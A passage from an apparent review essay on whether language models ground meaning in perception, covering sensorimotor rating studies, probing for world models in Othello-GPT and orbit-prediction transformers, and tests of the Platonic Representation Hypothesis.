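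Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weakness on movement. People may rarely write about how their bodies move, or concepts of action may depend more on having a body than concepts such as colour do. Only the second would suggest that more or better text could never help.

### Did the pictures help?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to sight. The strength of a dimension's relation to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, and about 26% when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved, which may mean that what a model learns from pictures spreads to related senses.

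But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. OpenAI has not published the full details of how it trained either model, and GPT-4 may also have more weights, different training text and more training on human feedback. Any of these could improve its ratings of visible things. To isolate the effect of vision, researchers would need to train two models that differed only in whether they received images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of vision from these other influences.

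Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model that is trained on text and does not take images, and it performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as support for their conclusion that language models are still weak on sensory and motor features. It also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level on these ratings without visual input, which is another reason to doubt that vision explains GPT-4's performance.

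Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, studied GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, its worst result across the 11 sensory and motor dimensions. They then trained the model further on human ratings of English words. On a separate test set, the correlation between how the model and people arranged words by similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

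The extra training used only numbers that people had chosen and gave GPT-4o-mini no new sense or body. Training on Dutch ratings still improved the model's ratings of English words, and its results on movement improved even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. The model may already have had much of the relevant information and learned how to express it as a rating. When Wu and colleagues trained it with questions and answers instead, its ratings improved only slightly, so some of the gain may be skill at this particular task. The human ratings also pass on other people's bodily experience, much as the training text does. In either case, a weak score in the original test is not a fixed limit.

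### What comes to mind

In a rating task, the question specifies which aspect of a word to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also looked at what models produce without that help. It tested 21 models on abstract words, which have no single object we can point to. A person thinking about art may come up with a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert, as Barsalou's theory would predict.

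Chlapanis and colleagues gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations per noun, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. This gave each noun a profile showing the share of answers in each category. The researchers then measured how well the models' profiles correlated with people's across all the nouns.

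The best correlation between a model and people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Although different companies built the models, they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

The scoring doesn't seem to explain the gap, since sorting three models' answers by hand barely changed the results. People answered about German words while the models received English translations, which may have widened the gap a little. But a second experiment with other words and categories found a similar gap: the best model score was 0.36, against a human ceiling of 0.91.

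Those ceilings are hard to compare with a single model's score because they measure agreement between the averages of two groups. In the second experiment, about 30 people responded to each word. If the averages of two groups that size correlate at 0.91, the standard formula for combining raters implies that one person's answers would correlate with a group average at about 0.48. The best model reached 0.36, helped by averaging over ten runs. The models' answers were therefore less typical than an ordinary person's, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with 0.91 suggests.

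The results were very different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models for ratings. Each model rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and how the noun relates to the rater's own movement. The best average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76. The researchers put the human ceiling for this task at about 0.89 in the main discussion but 0.78 in an appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best models are almost as close to the human average as a second group of people would be.

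| Model | Listing properties | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, senses | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.807 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.393 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |

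The ratings also partly repeat the work by Xu and colleagues, using newer models. The weakness on the senses has largely disappeared in the larger ones. The text-only Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 on the senses with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. The weakness on movement remains, although this test measured it with a single question.

The ability to process images did not guarantee a good score. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, scored 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that takes images, scored 0.30. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vision was what the earlier models lacked, though it isn't evidence that images do harm, since the two models may differ in other ways.

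### Knowing something and using it

The contrast between the two tasks suggests that models have much information about how words relate to the senses and emotions, but don't use it as people do when they aren't asked for it. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this in two of Google's smaller Gemma models. For most dimensions, they found internal features whose activity correlated with people's ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened a feature related to social matters, the model listed more social properties.

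Blind people show a milder form of the same pattern. In a study that Speed and colleagues describe, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people also listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people. People may be able to recall facts they learned from others when asked, but those facts may not be among the first things that come to mind.

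Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' heavy use of verbal associations to training on text prediction, and they doubt that larger models or more text will close the gap. The lack of improvement with size supports them. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the gap partly reflects how developers want chatbots to talk. Chatbots are trained to give informative answers, and one asked what "justice" brings to mind may give something like a definition because raters have rewarded such answers. A person in a psychology experiment is more likely to mention a courtroom drama or a quarrel with a brother.

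Models and people differ in what comes to mind for concrete words as well as for abstract ones like "justice", although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract words. The models did better on concrete words in the second experiment, but the best score was still only 0.53, against a human ceiling above 0.9.

### A structure learned from text

Other research finds much closer agreement. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. Their main model was Meta's LLaMA3-70B, which had learned from text. It gave the exact word 80% of the time after seeing one example of a description with its word, and 89% of the time after 24 examples.

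The researchers were more interested in what happened inside the model just before it answered. By then the model had turned the description into a vector, so they could measure how close the vector for "moon" was to the vectors for "sun" or "spoon". They did this for a large set of everyday objects and repeated it with different examples in the prompt. Once the prompt contained about 24 examples, adding more hardly changed the pattern of distances, so the model's arrangement of concepts was fairly stable.

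They then compared this arrangement with human judgements. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the model's distances correlated with the ratings at 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's vectors, which came from verbal descriptions, predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing.

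Text prediction can therefore produce an arrangement of concepts that resembles the human one, even for objects that people judged by looking. This is compatible with the findings of Chlapanis and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. A model may place "justice" close to "fairness" and far from "spoon", as people do, but not mention anger when asked what justice brings to mind. The odd-one-out result also does not rule out that pictures contain much information that descriptions omit.

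### Likeness is not ability

All these measures use people's responses as the standard. They are useful for studying the human mind and for deciding whether a model can replace people in an experiment. But they provide only indirect evidence about whether AI can match or exceed human intelligence, because a system can differ from people without being worse.

A model can describe concepts in a more human way without being more capable. Qwen3 8B is a small model that anyone can download, yet when it listed the properties of concepts, its lists resembled people's more closely than those of Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are far more capable at most things. Its more human associations with "justice" are no reason to choose it over them to write a program or check a proof. Likewise, after its extra training GPT-4o-mini rated words much more as people do, but it was no better at handling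 the things the words refer to.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that, across dozens of models, those whose arrangement of concepts was closest to LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do best on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But this compared the models with another capable model, not with people. Larger models trained on more data tend both to resemble each other and to score well, so the correlation doesn't show that the arrangement itself produces the ability.

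When a model's ratings differ from people's, the difference can still point to a real weakness. A model that misjudges which objects people hold in their hands may also give bad advice about how to pack a suitcase. But people's answers are not always right. In the study of animals by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. A typical dairy cow weighs more than most bears, so by weight the sighted participants were wrong. Yet the blind participants would receive a lower score on a test that measured similarity to sighted people. To find out what a model loses by learning from text alone, researchers need questions whose answers don't depend on what people think, such as where the pieces are on a game board after a series of moves.

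## Do models trained only to predict sequences learn how the world works?

A list of moves in a board game doesn't show where the pieces are, but predicting the next legal move requires knowing their positions. More generally, something outside a sequence, such as the pull of a star, often determines what comes next. A model that represents that thing should predict better than one that doesn't, which is the main reason to think that prediction could teach a model about more than its data.

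But there may be easier ways to predict well than learning how the world works. A commuter who has memorized "left at the bakery, right at the bank" can get to work without knowing how the town is laid out, but gets lost when a street closes. A model could similarly store a vast number of correlations that work on data like its training data and fail elsewhere. Rats can learn more than a fixed route. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

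A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that supports correct predictions in new situations. According to the same survey, researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. LeCun holds that models that generate text one piece at a time cannot, in principle, have them.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known early evidence against this view comes from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

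Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each square appeared in the data as an arbitrary symbol, so the model was not told that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had simply memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, which showed that the model had not simply memorised games.

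Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether Othello-GPT represented the board. The transformer processes a list of moves in a series of layers, each of which produces new vectors. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. The researchers trained the probes on the correct board states from some games and tested them on other games, without changing the model's weights.

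A probe might do well by computing the board itself, so the researchers also trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Those probes got about 26% of squares wrong, while the best probe on the trained model got 1.7% wrong. The probes on the random network still did better than always guessing "empty", which is wrong 47% of the time, because the network's vectors contain some information about the moves. The evidence for a learned representation is therefore the difference in probe error between the two networks.

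These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe could work on the same trained model if it was trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that such linear probes are over 99% accurate. So when a probe fails, the information may still be in the model in a form that nobody has looked for.

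### Altering what the model represents

A successful probe can also mislead, because a model's vectors may contain information that plays no part in its predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game and chose one square to change, for example from a white disc to a black one. They adjusted the model's vectors step by step until the probe's output matched the altered board, then let the model finish its calculation. If the model was using the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. They counted legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included as errors. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

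The researchers repeated the test with boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Correlations memorised from real games would be little help with such boards. Othello-GPT had therefore learned to represent the board, which never appeared in its data, and used that representation to predict moves.

### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of Meta language models trained on ordinary text, represents where real places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and recorded each model's internal vector at the end of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from that vector.

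They scored the probe with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.911 on places left out of the probe's training. It scored 0.835 on the years historical figures died, but only 0.359 on places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

However, the map might have come from the probe. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe trained on true coordinates could still learn where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training and then tested it on places there. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. The average was about 7% when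 the country was included in training and 16% when it was left out, still much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography, and acknowledge that the model may instead represent a hierarchy of regions. In a smaller Llama-2 model, they also held the activity of a single neuron (one of the network's arithmetic units) at different values, which changed the decade to which the model assigned a famous song, film and book.

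Llama-2 could have learned this only from text, which mentions that one town is an hour's drive from another or that a composer died before a war. The result fits Harnad's hunch that the structure of a large enough body of sentences partly resembles the structure of what they describe. But a map of where things are is only part of a world model. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that such maps belong to a fuller causal model but say they have not shown this.

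### Testing what a model does with a new task

An intervention shows that a model uses a representation for the task it learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that has learned how a domain works should also apply that knowledge when it learns new tasks in the domain, much as scientists use a theory to draw conclusions from a few new observations. The way a learner tends to generalize from data is its inductive bias, so Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not examine the model's internal representations.

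One of their examples is a row of five squares. An agent starts on square 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. It can't move left from square 1 or right from square 5. A model learns to predict the next move from long lists of moves, and the researchers then test it as follows:

1. They specify the true states, which here are the five squares.
2. They give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random. Suppose square 2 gets a 1.
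3. They train a copy of the model a little further on 100 examples, each labelled according to the square where the agent ends up. The list "right" ends on square 2, so its label is 1.
4. They ask the copy to label new lists. "Right, right, left" also ends on square 2, so a model that generalises by position should label it 1. A model that generalises by something else, such as the last move, may not.
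5. They repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels and compare the answers.

If φ(x) is the square where list x ends and m(x) is the label the model gives it, the two measures are

same-state score = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

different-state score = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where P is a probability over pairs of lists and sets of labels. A model that always answered 1 would get a perfect same-state score, so the researchers need the other score to catch it. They rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For Othello, the states are whole boards. The scores for transformers were:

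| Task | Model | Same-state score | Different-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five squares | No earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Five squares | Trained to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The transformer trained on Othello almost always predicted a legal move, yet this training did not improve its same-state score and lowered its score for telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the model tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they trained one of their models to draw the board, it often drew one that had some discs wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, which was enough for the task it had originally been trained on.

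This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier Othello results. A probe that gets 1.7% of squares wrong averages about one mistake per 64-square board, so its reading of the whole board was often imperfect. A model could also use the board to find legal moves without relying on it when learning something else.

The original training also helped with another task. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

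The network's design also mattered. On the row of five squares, an older type of network called an LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921, well above the transformer. An LSTM reads a list in order and carries forward a running summary, so it has to keep track of the position. A transformer can look back over the whole list at every step, which may make tracking the position less necessary.

### Planets without gravity

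The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues takes its inspiration from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not address, such as the path of a cannonball.

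Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and it could trace orbits accurately far ahead.

The researchers then applied the inductive bias probe. They defined the true state as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. They created 100 small tasks in which the answer was a simple function of this state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states, so the model had little tendency to generalise by Newtonian mechanics.

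A more direct test was to ask for the force itself. The researchers trained the model further on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was

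F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which does not even depend on distance. As a check, they gave the true state to a very simple method that copies the answers from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. In the simulation, planets don't attract one another and the sun doesn't move, so a planet's mass has no effect on its path and can't be worked out from the positions. The simple method was given the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose relative masses can be worked out from their motion, and the formula was wrong again.

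The researchers tried a small version of the test on three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the training data of all three models certainly included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

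The orbit experiment does not show that AI needs contact with reality, because the transformer did not lack data on how planets move. It was given the planets' positions rather than what people had written about them, and it had 10 million solar systems to learn from, whereas Kepler had only one. The positions came from a simulation, but they followed the same law as real planets.

### Changing the design of the model

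In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the model was built and trained. They made three changes.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the original model a random vector for each bin, as if it were a word, instead of ordinary numbers. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its vectors with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model that represents positions this imprecisely would struggle to work out distances, and so to learn a law that depends on them.

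In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The left side is the error in the map. More data reduces it, but more bins increase it slightly faster, so doubling the bins requires more than double the data to keep the error the same. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the model the coordinates as continuous numbers.

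This caused another problem. When a model predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the model to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

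With these two changes, the model learned Kepler's description of orbits. A linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the model's vectors with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The last change limited the model's input to the two most recent positions instead of 100. The R² for the force then rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

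The reason lies in Newton's laws of motion. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is its position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The last two positions supply everything on the right except the acceleration. A model that sees only those positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out something equivalent to the force.

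Liu and colleagues could read the force from the network using linear probes, but they point out that the network does not produce Newton's equation. The probes also can't show that the model would use the force in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. The problem was also easier. Every planet in Liu and colleagues' main dataset orbited the same sun, so its acceleration depended only on its position, whereas the masses of the suns in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues varied tenfold.

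The researchers also showed the model only two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more. Scientists looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. Models that saw more of the orbit predicted it better, so training that rewards only accurate prediction would favour Kepler's description over Newton's.

The results are still evidence against missing senses as the explanation. None of the changes gave the model a body or a new kind of sensor, and the last one reduced the data available to it. The model came to represent the force without any experience of lifting and dropping things, although supporters of embodiment could argue that such experience may have helped Newton to think of planets as subject to forces.

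Learning that orbits are ellipses without learning the law of gravitation doesn't put a model below the human level either. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries without that law, and very few people have ever discovered a law of nature. The orbit experiments are more relevant to the claim that AI will surpass people in science, where much of the work is finding laws that apply to new problems.

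### Family trees and grids of fruit

Researchers can't easily repeat the orbit experiment on a large general-purpose model, because its training data already describe Newton's law. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by describing a small new world in the prompt. The model can't have memorised that world, so it has to build any representation of it from the prompt.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. A typical prompt stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked how Alice and Carol are related. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered such questions correctly, even when the researchers replaced the names with random three-letter strings.

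To see how the models did it, the researchers combined vectors from two prompts. In the other prompt, Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They took the vectors for the first "Beth" out of the first family and put in the vectors for "Eve" from the second. If a model stores a relationship as a fact about a person, Eve should bring her mother Daisy with her. Instead, the model answered as if Alice were Eve's mother, Carol were Eve's daughter and Alice were Carol's grandmother. Eve had taken over Beth's place in the tree. The vectors seem to be roughly the sum of two parts, one for the name and one for the role:

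vector(name, role) ≈ v(name) + u(role)

Because the two parts are separate, a model can apply what it has learned about families to people it has not encountered before. Correlations between particular names could not provide this generalisation. But Qin and colleagues found no overall map of the family in the models, which mostly stored links between pairs of people and combined them when a question required it.

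The other study, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), found that a model can build a map and fail to use it. In its task, adapted from work by Lepori and colleagues, each point on a hidden grid has the name of a fruit. The model sees a list of fruits from a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring points. It then sees a few pairs of fruits, each two steps apart in the same direction, and has to make the same move from a new starting point. Lepori and colleagues had found that both open and commercial models failed, even where the grid could be read from inside the model.

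Matsutani and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt before the question. Each example used the same grid with the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer. The examples led the models to use information they already had. Nine models performed better, although probes could read the grid no better than before. In the three models they studied most closely, the examples changed how the models represented the grid, and erasing that representation harmed their answers more than it did without the examples.

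A failure like this is hard to blame on a lack of senses, since a few more lines of text reduced it. The improvement also means that researchers who test a model in only one way may underestimate what it can do. However, family trees and grids of fruit are very simple worlds that people made up for these tests. If prediction also leads models to represent the physical world, models trained on text and models trained on pictures should represent it in similar ways.

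## Do language models and vision models come to represent the world alike?

A photograph of a lighthouse is a grid of colours, and the sentence "a lighthouse stands on a rocky shore" is a string of letters. But both depend on the same scene, so a model trained on photographs and a model trained on sentences might come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are already converging, as they improve, on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are two sets of shadows cast by the same objects.

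If models learn the same structure from text as from images, a system without sight loses less than it seems to. Huh and colleagues say that a language model would then have "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without being trained on pictures, and that the main benefit of adding pictures might be that it needs fewer examples. They don't claim that a text-only model could interpret raw pixels. They compare it to a person born blind who, after gaining sight, can't at first recognise by eye the shapes they know by touch but quickly learns to.

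### Why the two might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations of the data will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these representations, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world, in which some events tend to happen close together in time. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If it learns this perfectly, the similarity between its vectors for observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

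log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each on its own. The value is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

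Colour gives a rough illustration. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in pictures, and took a second arrangement from language models. Both resembled the arrangement that human colour perception produces.

Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may never fully describe a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to converge only as far as the information in their data overlaps, and leave open whether that limit matters in practice.

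### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the first a set of pictures and the second the captions of those pictures. For each item, they list the k other items whose vectors are closest in each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score for item i is

score(i) = (number of items on both lists) / k

Suppose k is 3. The vision model's nearest neighbours for the lighthouse photograph are another lighthouse, a cliff and a pier. The language model's nearest neighbours for the photograph's caption are the captions of that same second lighthouse, the same cliff and a church. The lists share two of three items, so the score is 2/3. The average score over all items is 1 if the two models' lists always match and 0 if they never overlap. Two unrelated models would still share some neighbours by chance, so their average would be about k divided by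 the number of items.

Huh and colleagues compared models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). Better models of either kind agreed more with models of the other kind. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, so even those pairs shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement partly hidden by noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

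Other measures of similarity favour large models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some give high scores to unrelated sets of vectors when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data could produce.

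After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items no longer rose steadily as models grew. For one common measure, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

### A larger collection of pictures

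Two models can easily choose the same neighbours when the collection is small. If it contains only two cars, both models will probably pair them, because nothing else is similar. In a collection of millions, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that mentions the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in larger and larger collections. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

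Some fall in the score was inevitable, because being among the ten nearest of 15 million items is a much stricter condition than being among the ten nearest of 1,024. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the score expected by chance. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the lists of nearest items to a hundredth of the collection, the score between text and vision stayed steady. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about a hundredth, so the original experiment measured agreement on broad groupings, such as vehicles with vehicles. They found the same pattern when they compared text with video and with sound.

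The disagreement on detail might reflect what captions omit, since two vision models receive the same picture but a language model receives only a sentence about it. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement rose with longer descriptions but stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words, still below the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that vision models and language models each represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently.

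Judging by their own figures, the gap in detail may be smaller than this implies. They compared how models rank pairs of pictures by distance. Across the whole collection, text and vision models agreed 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Among pictures in the same category, the figure was 77–85%. On this measure, text and vision models share much of their fine structure, though not all of it. The descriptions also contained only what Gemini put into words, and a person writing for a particular purpose might include other details.

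Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including many newer ones. The newer models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge but did not agree more with vision models. A line fitted to the older models predicted this agreement worse than the newer models' average would have. On two measures closer to predicting text, the trend of better models agreeing more with vision models partly continued.

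### Better captions

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used several sets of captions to test whether language models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also agreed more with a vision model. Across 21 language models, the correlation was 0.46 on Wikipedia captions, which are often short and may describe little of what is in the picture. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of detailed descriptions written by people. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length. The correlation seems to depend on whether the captions clearly describe what is visible.

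With good captions, text and vision models also agreed more overall. Their scores were just above 0.3, higher than for CLIP, which was trained on matching pictures and text. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5.

These results answer only part of the criticism. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they measured broad agreement rather than the finer agreement that collapsed in a collection of millions. They also calculated a single correlation across older and newer models, which tests the newer ones less directly than checking whether they continue the older trend.

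A language model's agreement with vision models was strongly related to its scores on science questions, but not reliably related to its scores on mathematical word problems. A language model may therefore get better at mathematics without becoming more like a vision model, as we would expect if mathematics depends little on how things look.

Some evidence suggests that language models and vision models agree on more than broad categories. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well a simple formula could predict one model's vectors from the other's. Removing objects from the pictures made the predictions worse, but making the pictures grey or tilting them by 15 degrees did not notably worsen them. The study also used 1,000 prompts, each illustrated by two computer-generated pictures, and recorded which picture a person preferred. In every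 pairing of a vision model with a language model, the preferred pictures matched the prompt better than the rejected ones. But people may have preferred whichever picture showed more of what the prompt asked for, so this result mainly concerns details that the prompt mentions.

### Moving a concept between models

Similar arrangements might be of no use to either model. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a concept taken from one model would work inside another. For each word, they calculated the direction in which changing a model's internal vectors would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's directions into another's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can only work well if the two arrangements have much the same shape.

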